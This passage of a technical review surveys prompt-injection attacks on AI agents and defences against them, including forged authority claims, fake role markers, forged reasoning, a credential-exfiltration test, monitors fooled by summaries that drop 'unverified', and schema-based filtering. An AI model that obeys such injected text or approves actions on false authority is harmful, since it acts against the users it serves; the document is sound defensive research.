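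The two prompts differ in more than their output format. The structured one also has detailed rules about which requests count as attacks, with exceptions for the kind of harmless but forceful instructions that the test set contains. Some of the test set's labels are debatable. For example, one of the published "attacks" asks how a community can organise against government policies it dislikes. A prompt that explains what the developers count as an attack has an advantage on such cases, whatever order the answer comes in.

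Extra information in the prompt can by itself help a judge. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues asked GPT-5 to identify jailbreak attempts and name the technique. Adding a list of known techniques to the prompt raised detection from 60 of 91 attempts (65.9%) to 71 (78.0%). The 91 cases included no harmless conversations, so the figures do not measure whether false alarms also rose.

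Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WebSentinel*, also prefer specific questions to a general verdict. Their detector extracts the parts of a web page where attackers tend to put injections, such as pop-ups, forms and comments. A model then checks each part for problems such as a duplicated purpose or a misleading instruction. The detector was 12 points more accurate than the best competing detector, and they report that a plain yes-or-no question about each part was unreliable. However, WebSentinel compares the extracted text with the page's purpose, not with the user's task, so an injected request that suits the page could pass even if the user never wanted it.

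### Structure or extra computation

Extraction usually makes a model write more, which can improve an answer whatever the format. But in two of these studies, the direct versions also write out their reasoning before the verdict. These are Lee and Choi's original detector and the unstructured judge in *Hallucination as Exploit*. The structured versions therefore outperform free-form reasoning, though CmdCompare uses more compute because it replaces one call with several.

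The best-controlled comparison is in *Know Thy Enemy* (2026), where Chang, Li and colleagues present InstruCoT, a method for fine-tuning a model to resist injections. The model learns to list every instruction in its input without judging it, decide whether each one violates the system prompt, and then respond only to those that don't. For comparison, they trained the same models without the written analysis. The defence rates below are the shares of attacks resisted, averaged over four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

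| Attacks | Trained without the analysis | Trained with the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that change the model's behaviour | 53.5% | 91.5% |
| Indirect injections that change the model's behaviour | 60.1% | 93.4% |
| Indirect injections that lead gradually from the original topic to the request | 15.1% | 87.7% |
| Requests for harmful content | 83.5% | 90.9% |

The third row is a subset of the second and has the largest gain. Listing instructions one by one should help most in these cases, because the topic changes gradually, with no obvious boundary between the legitimate text and the injection. The gain was much smaller for harmful content, which a model can often recognise without comparing it with anything.

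These differences are far too large to dismiss as noise, but they do not isolate the effect of the format. Chang and colleagues did not train a version that writes free-form reasoning of the same length. GPT-4.1 wrote the training analyses, so the smaller models learned from a stronger model's explanations as well as from the format. The attacks were also fixed in advance.

Other results suggest that more computation does not always help. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, the five-sample vote took almost ten times as long as the judge with quotations and trust labels, and approved slightly more unsafe actions. Le and colleagues found that turning on a model's built-in reasoning never raised the F1 of their structured judge. Combining judges helped only sometimes. The best pair raised F1 from 88.0 to 89.6, but every group of four did worse than the best three of its members. Separating the two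 explanations would require giving the extra computation to a judge that answers directly, which none of these tests did.

Even when a detector writes its analysis first, its verdict may not follow from that analysis. *CourtGuard* (2025) compares a single-model detector with a multi-agent one. The single model's analysis often seemed to treat the prompt as an attack from the start, for example by calling it innocent only "at first glance". *CourtGuard* suggests that this may have helped the model catch attacks.

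### Detectors that record all three items

No published detector appears to output a goal, an authority claim and requested actions together, though a company may use one privately. Two published works come close.

*PI-Hunter* (2026) describes an automated system that tests agents for injection weaknesses. Its evaluator checks whether the agent departed from the user's task, whether retrieved text contains instructions or authority-like claims, whether the agent prioritized that text over its own policy, and whether it used tools in unexpected ways. These criteria touch on all three items, but they score the agent's run, and the rubric has no fields for what the attacker wanted, who supposedly approved it or which steps the text requested.

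McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, proposes a much fuller record, meant for security analysts who want to compare attacks with different wording. It has seven components:

- the harmless-looking content that carries the attack
- the way it reaches the model
- any concealment
- any text that makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction
- privilege escalation, which covers both getting round the model's refusals and misusing permissions that the agent already has
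- the payload, an ordered list of what the attacker wants done
- the channel through which results return to the attacker.

Each entry in the payload can specify the type of objective, the tool capability sought, how the attacker manipulates the tool's inputs and the intended effect. McHugh gives three differently worded requests for a customer's record and labels them all the same way. The order of entries matters because an attacker may first ask which tools exist and then use one to read files.

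The table below applies this record to the supplier's email from the invoice example.

| Item | Where it would go in McHugh's record | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: future payments reach a new account | Payload, as the type of objective and the effect | A comparison with the user's request for a summary |
| Authority claim: the finance director approved the change | Privilege escalation, as misuse of existing permissions | A field for the director's name or for evidence of approval |
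| Requested action: replace the account number | Payload, as the tool capability sought | Little, if the analyst also notes the new number |

The middle row is the weakest match. In one of McHugh's examples, an attacker describes a request as an authorised diagnostic, and the record lists that claim under misuse of permissions. An analyst can learn from this how the attack works, but not whose approval a detector should check.

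McHugh designed the record for people to fill in and leaves an automatic classifier to future work. There are no detection results for the record. Analysts may disagree about where one objective ends and the next begins, and an automatic extractor would have the same problem.

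## Experiments on claimed authority

Under the decision rule, a detector never treats an authority claim as permission and uses it only to identify whom to ask. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as a way for untrusted content to borrow the user's authority, since the agent already holds the user's permissions and needs only a reason to use them. *MetaPI* (2026) includes a case in which an attacker presents a new delivery address as a platform-approved relocation. Controlling the text field does not give the attacker the right to redirect the user's delivery.

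How much harm a false claim does depends on how the agent reacts to it, and on how any monitor that checks the agent reacts. Researchers have tested both. (Some injections claim no authority at all, and this field of the record cannot catch them.)

### Claims in prose and claims in formatting

PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text. Two of its six classes involve authority. In structural spoofing, the attacker imitates the formatting that marks a trusted source, using fake role labels (such as a system label above the request), control tokens, invented conversation turns or counterfeit tool results. In social engineering, the attacker uses ordinary prose to give a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority like "I am the administrator."

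The table lists the taxonomy's seven kinds of prose claim. The last column suggests where a detector could check each one.

| Kind of claim | What the writer asserts | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Insider identity | The writer is an administrator, a developer or the AI provider | The authenticated account that sent the text |
| Expert credentials | The writer has professional standing | A professional register, though credentials alone give no right to instruct the agent |
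| Official notice | A new policy or law requires the action | The organisation's own copy of the policy |
| Requester impersonation | The writer is the user who set the task | The session in which the user typed the task |
| Document guise | The request is part of a manual, legal text or similar document | The original document |
| Consent | Someone has already given permission | The approval record, or the person named |
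| Endorsement | A third party vouches for the request | The third party |

Damianakis and Psounis classify any text that names who granted permission as a consent claim, so the supplier's email from the invoice example makes one. Consent claims closely resemble endorsements, and an extractor might confuse the two. That would matter little for detection, since both lead to a check with the finance director.

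Confusing prose with formatting would matter more, because the two need different remedies. Software can remove or escape control tokens in an email before the model reads it, since no honest sender needs them. A claim about the finance director is ordinary prose that software can't escape, so somebody has to verify it outside the text.

Attackers who face a live defence seem to use both forms heavily. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from published benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a defended email assistant. Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of the benchmark templates and 76% of the competition ones. Social engineering, which in their labels also covers emotional appeals, threats and other forms of pressure, appeared in 29% and 67%. How often attackers use a form is weak evidence that it works, because only about 2% of the distinct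 entries in LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their objective.

Benchmarks cover these claims unevenly. Social engineering appears in 89% of AgentDojo's templates but in none from InjecAgent, another agent benchmark. AgentDojo's best-known template is written as if it came from the user, so a good score there is little evidence of good performance on claims that a third person has given permission. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for systems with several agents, tests a different kind of claim by falsely stating in the user's query that a trusted figure requested the action.

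### Measuring whether a model mistakes text for the user's

Models can carry out an injected request almost as often as a real one if it successfully imitates a trusted role. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested such imitations in AgentDojo's workspace tasks. The models carried out the injected requests at 63.1% to 103.6% of the rate at which they did the same tasks for the user. However, the test let the attacker insert any characters without escaping, so it is close to a worst case for formatting attacks.

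Escaping removes only the exact markers that a system uses, and cruder imitations can work too. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside models to find out why. They took 250 passages of ordinary text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a simple linear classifier, which they call a role probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. The words were the same in all five versions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. For a token t with activation hₜ, the measure of interest is

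Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ),

the probability the probe assigns to the user role.

Ye and colleagues applied the probes to messages that people had typed to chatbots. Average Userness was between 84% and 99.7% in four open models when the messages had the correct user markers. It stayed between 76% and 88% when the same messages had tool markers, although it should have dropped to almost zero. The style of the text affected Userness much more than the marker did.

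A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness predicts what an agent does. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-20b. The user asked it for a short summary of a web page, and the page contained a command to find a file of secret credentials and upload it to an outside site. The researchers put this same command inside 212 templates. Of these, 73 stated a source in plain words, 42 used headers from other models' chat formats, 67 used small variations on such headers, and 30 were controls with no role signal.

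The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations of a template and one of ten Wikipedia pages. They recorded whether the agent uploaded the file in each attempt, and measured Userness only over the words of the command. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating that the user wrote the command was often enough to change how the model represented it.

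User-declaring templates might just be better attacks for some unrelated reason. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that includes the declared role:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01u + d,

where u is Userness as a fraction, and d is 0.84 if the template names the user as the source, −0.64 if it names a tool, and 0 if it names the assistant. Among templates that declare the same role, an increase of 0.1 in u multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. The declared role also matters separately. At u = 0.3, the equation predicts success in 62% of attempts for a command attributed to the user, 41% for the assistant and 27% for a tool.

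This is good evidence that Userness captures something that affects the agent's behaviour, but gpt-oss-20b was an unusually easy target. In a separate test of the same type of attack, fake user commands succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% against the other models. When the attacker added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that the upload was justified, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

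In a chat test with harmful requests, forged reasoning succeeded about as often with absurd justifications (60%) as with plausible ones (63%). Rewriting the same arguments in a different style reduced success from 61% to 10%. A detector that passes an authority claim because it sounds reasonable would be relying on plausibility, which had little effect on whether these attacks succeeded.

Ye and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a text's true role and its measured role might reveal an injection, but they leave this to future work. Such a detector would probably raise many false alarms, because emails and reviews are full of ordinary human writing. The chatbot messages scored as user text inside tool markers even though they weren't injections.

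### Authority compared with other reasons to comply

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, compared claimed authority with other ways of presenting the same request. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, attempted 20 office tasks with an injection in the first tool result. All four versions of the injection had the same attacker's target and requested action.

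| Framing | How the attacker presented the request | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An urgent official or system order | 12 of 20 (60%) | 39–78% |
| Helpful | A step that would make the answer complete | 11 of 20 (55%) | 34–74% |
| Persona | The duty of a new operating mode for the agent | 15 of 20 (75%) | 53–89% |
| Neutral | A plain instruction with no reason | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11–47% |

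Injections that claimed authority outperformed the plain, neutral instruction by 35 percentage points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). They did no better than the helpful or persona versions. Rashidi reports that no pairwise comparison was significant, but tested each framing only against authority. Fisher's exact test on the persona and neutral counts, treating the trials as independent, gives p ≈ 0.004. Framing therefore seems to matter, but authority has no clear advantage over other pretexts. The authority texts also included urgency and orders to override earlier instructions, so authority may not explain the whole gap.

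Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the authority texts. In 9 of the 20 tasks with the injection in the first tool result, it called no tools, so it never received the text. The other 11 tasks, in which it called at least one tool, are too few to rule out a true injection success rate of 20%.

Claimed authority had a larger advantage in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which tests injections in long documents. The attacker posed as a conference committee, a hiring manager, a senior engineer or an IT administrator, depending on the task. *LongPIBench* compares this "authority spoofing" with five older attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions or pretending that its task was finished. Each cell below gives the attacker's success rate with no attack, the best of the five older attacks and authority spoofing, on 100 synthetic documents per task.

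| Task | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a research paper | 1 / 60 / 79% | 3 / 100 / 100% |
| Screening a CV | 5 / 29 / 98% | 7 / 100 / 100% |
| Summarising email | 0 / 2 / 68% | 0 / 25 / 70% |
| Reviewing code | 27 / 41 / 86% | 13 / 34 / 87% |

Authority spoofing raised attack success most where the older attacks usually failed, as in GPT-4.1's email summaries. It could not improve on the older attacks in Llama's paper reviews and CV screening, where they already succeeded every time. More recent models were also vulnerable. Averaged over the four tasks, authority spoofing succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6, compared with 8% without an attack.

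These figures probably overstate the effect of authority itself. In the published example for paper review, the supposed committee also praises the paper and says it has already decided to accept it, so the model receives false evidence about the paper as well as a claim of authority. In the email task, the attack succeeds if the summary includes the attacker's link, but a faithful summary could reasonably mention a notice from the IT department and its link even if the model hadn't followed any injected instructions. The benchmark also contains no agents, so it doesn't test whether a model would move money or change a record on the same authority.

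Existing detectors performed badly on these documents. On email threads with authority spoofing, Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack but flagged 95% of clean threads. Its predecessor flagged 1% of clean threads but missed 98% of attacks. PIShield, another of the nine detectors, had no false alarms on code reviews and missed only 13% of attacks there, but it missed 85% of attacks in email. Document length probably contributed to these failures, so the authority claims may not have caused them.

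### When a handoff drops the word "unverified"

A false claim can also gain credibility inside the system without the attacker doing anything more. Many monitors read a summary or a stored note instead of the original evidence. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied what happens when the summary keeps the claim that an action is authorised but leaves out that nobody has verified it.

Hu wrote 16 safe actions and 40 risky ones that would be legitimate only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Eleven language models acted as monitors and decided whether to approve each action under four conditions. The note accompanying the action contained no claim of authorisation, a planning agent's claim marked as unverified, a statement without further detail that the action was authorised, or a statement that the authorisation was verified. The table gives approval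 rates for the risky actions for five of the monitors. For the open models, these are average probabilities of the answer "approve".

| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Status missing | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
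| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Claims with no verification status had almost the same effect as verified ones. The "unverified" marker made a clear difference for the first four monitors and one other, but the rest mostly approved the actions anyway. Qwen2.5 3B approved 4% of the actions without a claim and nearly all of them with one, even when the claim was marked "unverified".

CmdCompare hides authority claims from the final judge by passing on only the requested command. In these experiments, hiding the claims would have protected Qwen2.5 3B, but a claim marked as unverified was a useful warning for Qwen2.5 14B, which approved only 9% of the risky actions when it saw one and 75% when it saw no claim.

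Hu's main comparison removes both the word "unverified" and the name of the agent making the claim. A further test separated the effects of these two changes. Qwen2.5 14B approved 16% of risky actions with the "unverified" marker and 87% when the note included only a statement that the requester had reported the authorisation. In this test, naming the source of a claim was no substitute for stating whether anyone had checked it.

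Ordinary software components often lose a note's unverified status. It disappeared in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries by five models, and in 36% to 90% of cases when models compressed notes for long-term memory. Hu then built a chain in which one model summarised the note, another compressed it and a third decided whether to approve a risky action. Approval rose from at most 5% with the unverified marker intact to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

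However, the monitors also rejected between 47% and 100% of the safe actions when the marker was intact, and none after the summary and compression. The marker seems to have made them more likely to reject any action, safe or unsafe, so preserving it would prevent some bad approvals but also cause many needless refusals.

Hu tried several text-based fixes. A better summariser preserved the wording about verification 98% of the time, up from 59%, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. The summary often put the authorisation first and the caveat in a separate sentence at the end. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims removed the problem for two of the Qwen models, made it worse for a smaller one, and led Llama to reject many safe actions even when the authorisation was verified. Most of the monitors were small or old, so current frontier models may do better.

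### Claimed source, actual source and verification status

Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the specific claim, but didn't build or test such a system. An extraction record that follows this advice needs three separate fields for each authority claim: the source the text names, the source that actually supplied the text, and the result of any check.

Surapani and colleagues' review explains why one source field is not enough. They distinguish a record of who holds authority and has delegated it from a record of where each piece of content came from. An inbox belongs in both records, because the user can authorise the agent to read it while strangers write its contents. The detector looks up the claimed source in the record of authority and gets the actual source from the record of content.

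The supplier's email contains two claims, so it needs two entries.

| Field | "We are your supplier" | "The finance director approved this" |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed source | The supplier | The finance director |
| Actual source | An outside email account, according to the mail server | The same outside email account |
| Verification status | Unverified: nobody has contacted the supplier | Unverified: the company has no record of an approval |

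A language model can fill in the claimed source, since that requires only reading the email. Software should copy the actual source from the mail server's records and set every status to "unverified" until a check outside the email succeeds. Claude Opus 4.7's labels rarely matched the records in *Hallucination as Exploit*, so letting a model guess the status would be risky.

Keeping the claims separate prevents a check on one from validating the other. Suppose a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file and learns that the email is genuine. This verifies the first claim but not the second, and a supplier has no authority to change its customer's payment records. The verification status must also apply to the exact request. If the director had approved a different account number, a note that reads only "approval verified" would let the wrong number through. The checks on tool arguments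 described later address this problem.

The fields matter most when another agent takes over. A summariser might reduce the email to "The finance director has approved the supplier's new bank details", the kind of note Hu's monitors usually approved. With the record attached, ordinary code can still detect that the approval came from an outside account and that nobody has verified it. The user asked only for a summary of invoices, so the code flags the change. It would also flag an honest supplier's request, which would have to wait until the director confirmed it.

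## Tool result parsing, which admits only the data a task needs

The methods so far identify the requests in untrusted text. An agent can instead decide in advance which data it needs, copy only that data out of the text and discard the rest, including any request. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a system of this kind, based on two observations. The first is that tools often return more than the agent needs. An agent that looks up a contact's email address may also receive a phone number, a postal address and free-text comments, and the comments could contain a hidden request. The second is that the data the agent needs usually has a predictable form, such as a date or an age between 0 and 120.

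### Naming the data before the call

The main module, ParseData, works in two steps. After the agent chooses a tool and its arguments, ParseData prompts the model to specify the data it expects back. The model lists the minimum it needs, with a description, a type and any format or limit for each item. It writes this list, called a schema, before the tool runs, so the text the tool returns can't influence the schema.

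When the result arrives, a second prompt gives the model the result and the schema. The model has to fill each field with a value from the result, ignore any instructions there, and write "None" if it finds no value. The agent receives the completed fields instead of the original result.

In the invoice example, the user wants a summary, so the model's expected fields might be a supplier name, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. The request to change the payee account and the finance director's supposed approval fit none of these fields, so neither reaches the agent if ParseData works.

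Yu and colleagues say their method verifies formats, but their published prompts only tell the model which format to use, and that model is also reading the attacker's text. Software would enforce the format more reliably. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the main model providers can compile a schema into a grammar that restricts which tokens the model may produce at each step, so the output always fits the schema. The same study found that this can make the extracted values less accurate, especially with complex schemas.

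### A date field and a summary field

In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks how many appointments she has on 15 May 2024 and wants a summary of each description. One event is a client meeting, and an attacker has added a request to its description, asking the agent to email an outside address.

| Field | Rule | Correct value | Room for the attacker's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Year, month and day as numbers | 2024-05-15 | None, if software enforces the format |
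| Summary of the description | Free text | Introductory meeting with the clients | Plenty, because the model may copy or paraphrase the request |

A field with N permitted values can carry at most log₂ N bits of information. A date in 2024 has 366 possible values, or about 8.5 bits, and none of them is an instruction. Even if a 200-character summary contains only lower-case letters and spaces, it has 27²⁰⁰ possible values, or about 951 bits, which is enough for a detailed request.

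*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) keeps free text away from the agent that chooses actions. A separate model reads the untrusted text and may return only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. The design also limits how many values the model can return, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. The paper tests the design on three agents.

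| Agent | Data that reaches the agent | Utility without / with the defence | Attack success without / with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling | Meeting times from a preset list | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing | Bug categories, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The defence did not reduce success on tasks that needed only a few numbers or time slots, but it reduced the bug-fixing agent's successes by a third, because programmers explain bugs in prose that the schema leaves out.

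Yu and colleagues allow free text and add a second module, CheckTool, for tasks that need a lot of it. CheckTool gives the tool result to the model and checks whether it responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text passes. Otherwise, CheckTool either returns an error to the agent or has the model delete the words that triggered the call. In the calendar example, an attempt to send an email would reveal the injection. But the deletion prompt doesn't include the user's task, so CheckTool could also remove a request that the user wanted the agent to follow.

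### Results on AgentDojo

Yu and colleagues tested three open models on AgentDojo with three fixed attack templates. The table below covers the strongest template, which presents the injected request as an important message from the user. Each cell gives utility without an attack, utility under attack and the attack success rate.

| Defence | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
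| None | 61.9 / 56.3 / 26.4% | 49.5 / 35.1 / 22.2% | 83.5 / 66.0 / 29.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 classifier | 39.2 / 31.4 / 4.1% | 34.0 / 25.0 / 5.3% | 37.1 / 36.2 / 6.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after the data | 69.1 / 65.5 / 14.8% | 54.6 / 44.3 / 11.8% | 77.3 / 68.0 / 16.9% |
| Marking untrusted text with delimiters | 70.1 / 59.4 / 23.3% | 50.5 / 35.2 / 13.2% | 80.4 / 66.8 / 25.1% |
| Tool filter | 64.9 / 56.9 / 5.7% | 44.3 / 35.9 / 5.6% | 72.2 / 65.5 / 7.9% |
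| ParseData alone | 54.6 / 54.3 / 4.5% | 38.1 / 33.4 / 1.7% | 63.9 / 58.8 / 2.0% |
| CheckTool alone | 53.6 / 53.3 / 2.4% | 33.0 / 35.1 / 2.3% | 42.3 / 57.9 / 2.1% |
| ParseData, then CheckTool | 48.5 / 52.4 / 0.5% | 28.9 / 26.0 / 0.0% | 45.4 / 47.4 / 0.1% |
| CheckTool, then ParseData | 44.3 / 49.8 / 0.3% | 27.8 / 31.0 / 0.2% | 37.1 / 49.3 / 0.0% |

Running ParseData and then CheckTool stopped almost every attack, but it cut the number of clean tasks Qwen3-32B completed from 81 to 44 out of 97. Yu and colleagues call the utility under attack competitive, but it was lower with every model than that of the tool filter, which has a model choose the necessary tools in advance. In a different set-up, IntentGuard stopped most template attacks on Qwen3-32B with no loss of utility on clean tasks.

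In one variant, ParseData also received the full conversation. With this variant, Qwen3-32B had the same clean utility as with the tool filter (72.2%) and a lower attack success rate (1.2% versus 7.9%). The extra context lowered utility for the other two models.

With CheckTool first, all three models completed a larger share of tasks under attack than without an attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that the filtering causes mistakes on clean data but helps during attacks. AgentDojo's way of counting tasks may explain this better. It counts each user task once without an attack but once per attacker goal under attack, so environments with many attacker goals have more weight in the results under attack. Undefended gpt-oss-120b showed a similar rise, from 61.9% without an attack to 64.5% under one of the weaker attack templates.

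Some of the lost utility probably comes from ordinary extraction errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, with no attacker involved. The models' output almost always fitted the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "American".

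The three templates are also an easy test for some newer models. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 58.6% of the time against undefended GPT-4o-mini but only 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator using Claude Haiku 4.5 would therefore lose utility for almost no added protection against such attacks. The attackers using these templates also did not adapt to ParseData, for instance by wording a request to look like the value of an expected field. *PARSE* (2026), which describes a related defence that extracts facts from professional documents, also leaves adaptive attackers to future work. On real company documents, that defence reduced attack success only slightly, and the reduction was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

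### False values that fit the schema

A schema limits what kind of value can pass but doesn't check whether the value is true. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address but finds the attacker's, which ParseData lets through because it has the right format. Stopping the payment would require a check on the outgoing tool call.

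Akdemir and Levy measured how far an attacker can distort values without breaking a schema. Their 2025 study, *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, used a system at the job site Indeed that rates how well a CV meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. The software forces the model's output to follow the schema, so an injection can't make the model return an arbitrary message to the recruiter.

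The researchers placed one of ten injections in the CVs, repeating it three times under its own heading. Some injections imitated system messages, others appealed to pity, and one stated that the chief executive had personally vetted the candidate. The researchers tested every combination of the ten injections, five OpenAI models, twelve prompt arrangements and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments, each covering 485 criteria. They counted an attack as successful if it significantly reduced the share of 0 ratings.

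In one experiment, GPT-4.1 received the CVs as tool results, with no warning about injections. It gave 132 ratings of zero for the original CVs and none after the researchers added a fake system override. The manipulated ratings still fitted the schema, so a format check would not have caught them.

Success rates ranged from 0.8% for o4-mini to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. The next table shows the effect of several mitigations, averaged over the five models. The second output format also required a yes-or-no field for whether the CV contained an injection attempt.

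| How the prompt presented the CV | Ratings only | Ratings and yes-or-no field |
|---|---|---|
| In the system message, no warning | 50% | 54% |
| In a user message, no warning | 52% | 34% |
| In a tool result, no warning | 54% | 34% |
| In a tool result, inside tags, with a warning to treat it only as information | 30% | 14% |
| In a user message, inside tags, between warnings that the candidate is attempting manipulation | 4% | 4% |
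| All twelve arrangements | 30.3% | 22.5% |

When the prompt had no warning, the extra field helped in most arrangements, perhaps because it made the model consider whether the CV was hostile. The strongest warnings helped much more, and the few attacks that still succeeded were all against GPT-4.1 nano. Akdemir and Levy also tested the same warnings on clean CVs and saw little downside, except that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. But they mainly tracked the number of zeros and did not measure whether the warnings made the ratings less accurate overall.

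The success rates are also less exact than they look, because the paper describes a correction for the number of comparisons but its totals match the uncorrected results. For GPT-4.1, the paper reports 23 successes in 240 tests, and only 18 remain after the correction. The measure also excludes damage in the other direction. With the strongest warnings, an injection posing as a system test increased GPT-4.1 nano's zero ratings from 144 to 315. The study counts this as a failed attack, although at least 171 of the 485 ratings had changed.

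*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 CVs and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of the injections contained no instructions, only data such as a list of skills in white text on a white background. A false skill fits a "skills" field and contains no goal or requested action to extract. On a sample of 10,000 CVs, PromptArmor caught 7% of the injections and Prompt Guard caught 5%. The paper's own two detectors look for text that software can extract but a person can't see on the page, so they would miss a false claim in visible text. A manual check of 100 CVs that both detectors flagged found no false alarms.

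An attacker can also mislead the extraction step about which field a value belongs to. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes text that imitates the quotation marks and brackets separating one field from the next. Undefended models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when asked to extract or count items in JSON, a common data format. Ordinary code that reads the fields before the model does should avoid this particular mistake.

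### Filtering without an alarm

The most successful injection in Akdemir and Levy's study cited the chief executive and worked in 46.7% of tests. The schema had no field for authority claims, so a recruiter who sees only a row of high ratings can't tell that a false claim in the CV produced them.

ParseData loses the same kind of information even when it works perfectly. In the invoice example, the user gets a correct summary, and nobody learns that someone tried to redirect the company's payments. The attacker can send the same email to a colleague whose assistant has no such filter. If the supplier really had changed banks, the company wouldn't learn that either.

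CheckTool can already supply an alarm, because a triggered call names the requested tool and its arguments. An operator could log that call before the model deletes the text that triggered it. For this purpose CheckTool should run before ParseData, since otherwise it can catch only the requests that ParseData failed to remove. The yes-or-no field in the CV study could also raise an alarm, but Akdemir and Levy report its effect on the ratings, not how often its answers were right. Logging everything that ParseData discards would give the most complete record, but most of that text is harmless, so a detector would still have to find the requests in it.

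## CapLite and other checks on requested actions

ParseData can pass an attacker's account number to the agent because the number has the right format, but a defender can still inspect the payment before the money moves. To act, an agent must produce a tool call, which names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that a schema defines each function and that the application's own code carries out the call the model suggests, so that code can also block the call.

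The wording of the injection doesn't matter when the check looks only at the tool call. An attacker may have written an order, a hint or a fake policy notice in any language, but the resulting call is still "update payee record", with a supplier and an account number. The requested action is already in separate fields, so no model has to extract it from prose. But the check misses harm that doesn't pass through a tool, such as a phishing link in a summary.

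### OpenAI's Guardrails check

OpenAI Guardrails, the library whose jailbreak prompt Le and colleagues tested, also has a check for injections. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes how a language model compares a proposed tool call with the user's goal before the tool runs, then compares the returned data with that goal afterward. If a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the check should stop both a call that wires money and a weather result that includes the user's bank balance.

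Each check records the user's goal, the call or tool output under review, a verdict, and a score from 0 to 1 for confidence that the action is misaligned. It also records the threshold for raising an alarm, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's example. Developers can add an observation, which describes what the agent is doing, and evidence from the conversation. OpenAI recommends leaving both out in production because this cuts the median delay by 40% on average without hurting detection. The record has no field for authority claims or the attacker's goal.

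The check flags unrelated calls, harmful operations that the user didn't request, and unrelated private data. It passes reasonable steps towards the user's goal, even inefficient ones, so it allows supporting steps that a literal comparison would block. But a language model makes the decision, and at the second checkpoint it may also read the attacker's text. If the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, a payment to the wrong account could pass as a reasonable step.

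OpenAI's benchmark combines 949 attacked and 97 clean AgentDojo runs with 537 synthetic attacks. The default model, GPT-4.1-mini, ranked a random attack above a random clean run 98.7% of the time, yet it caught no attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. One false alarm among 97 clean runs is a rate of 1.03%, so this measure allows none, and a single clean run with the highest score could reduce the detection rate to zero. At a threshold that caught 95% of the attacks, the reported precision implies only one or two false alarms. The benchmark is too small to show whether the check would meet the 1% standard in use. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reported that the same model caught 98.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but on 1,000 synthetic runs.

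By default, the library rejects a flagged call and lets the agent continue, so the agent can still complete the user's task after an attack. OpenAI's *Quickstart* says that execution also continues if the check fails to run, unless the developer turns on a strict mode. But for authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking the action when a review times out.

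### Which arguments need the user's authority

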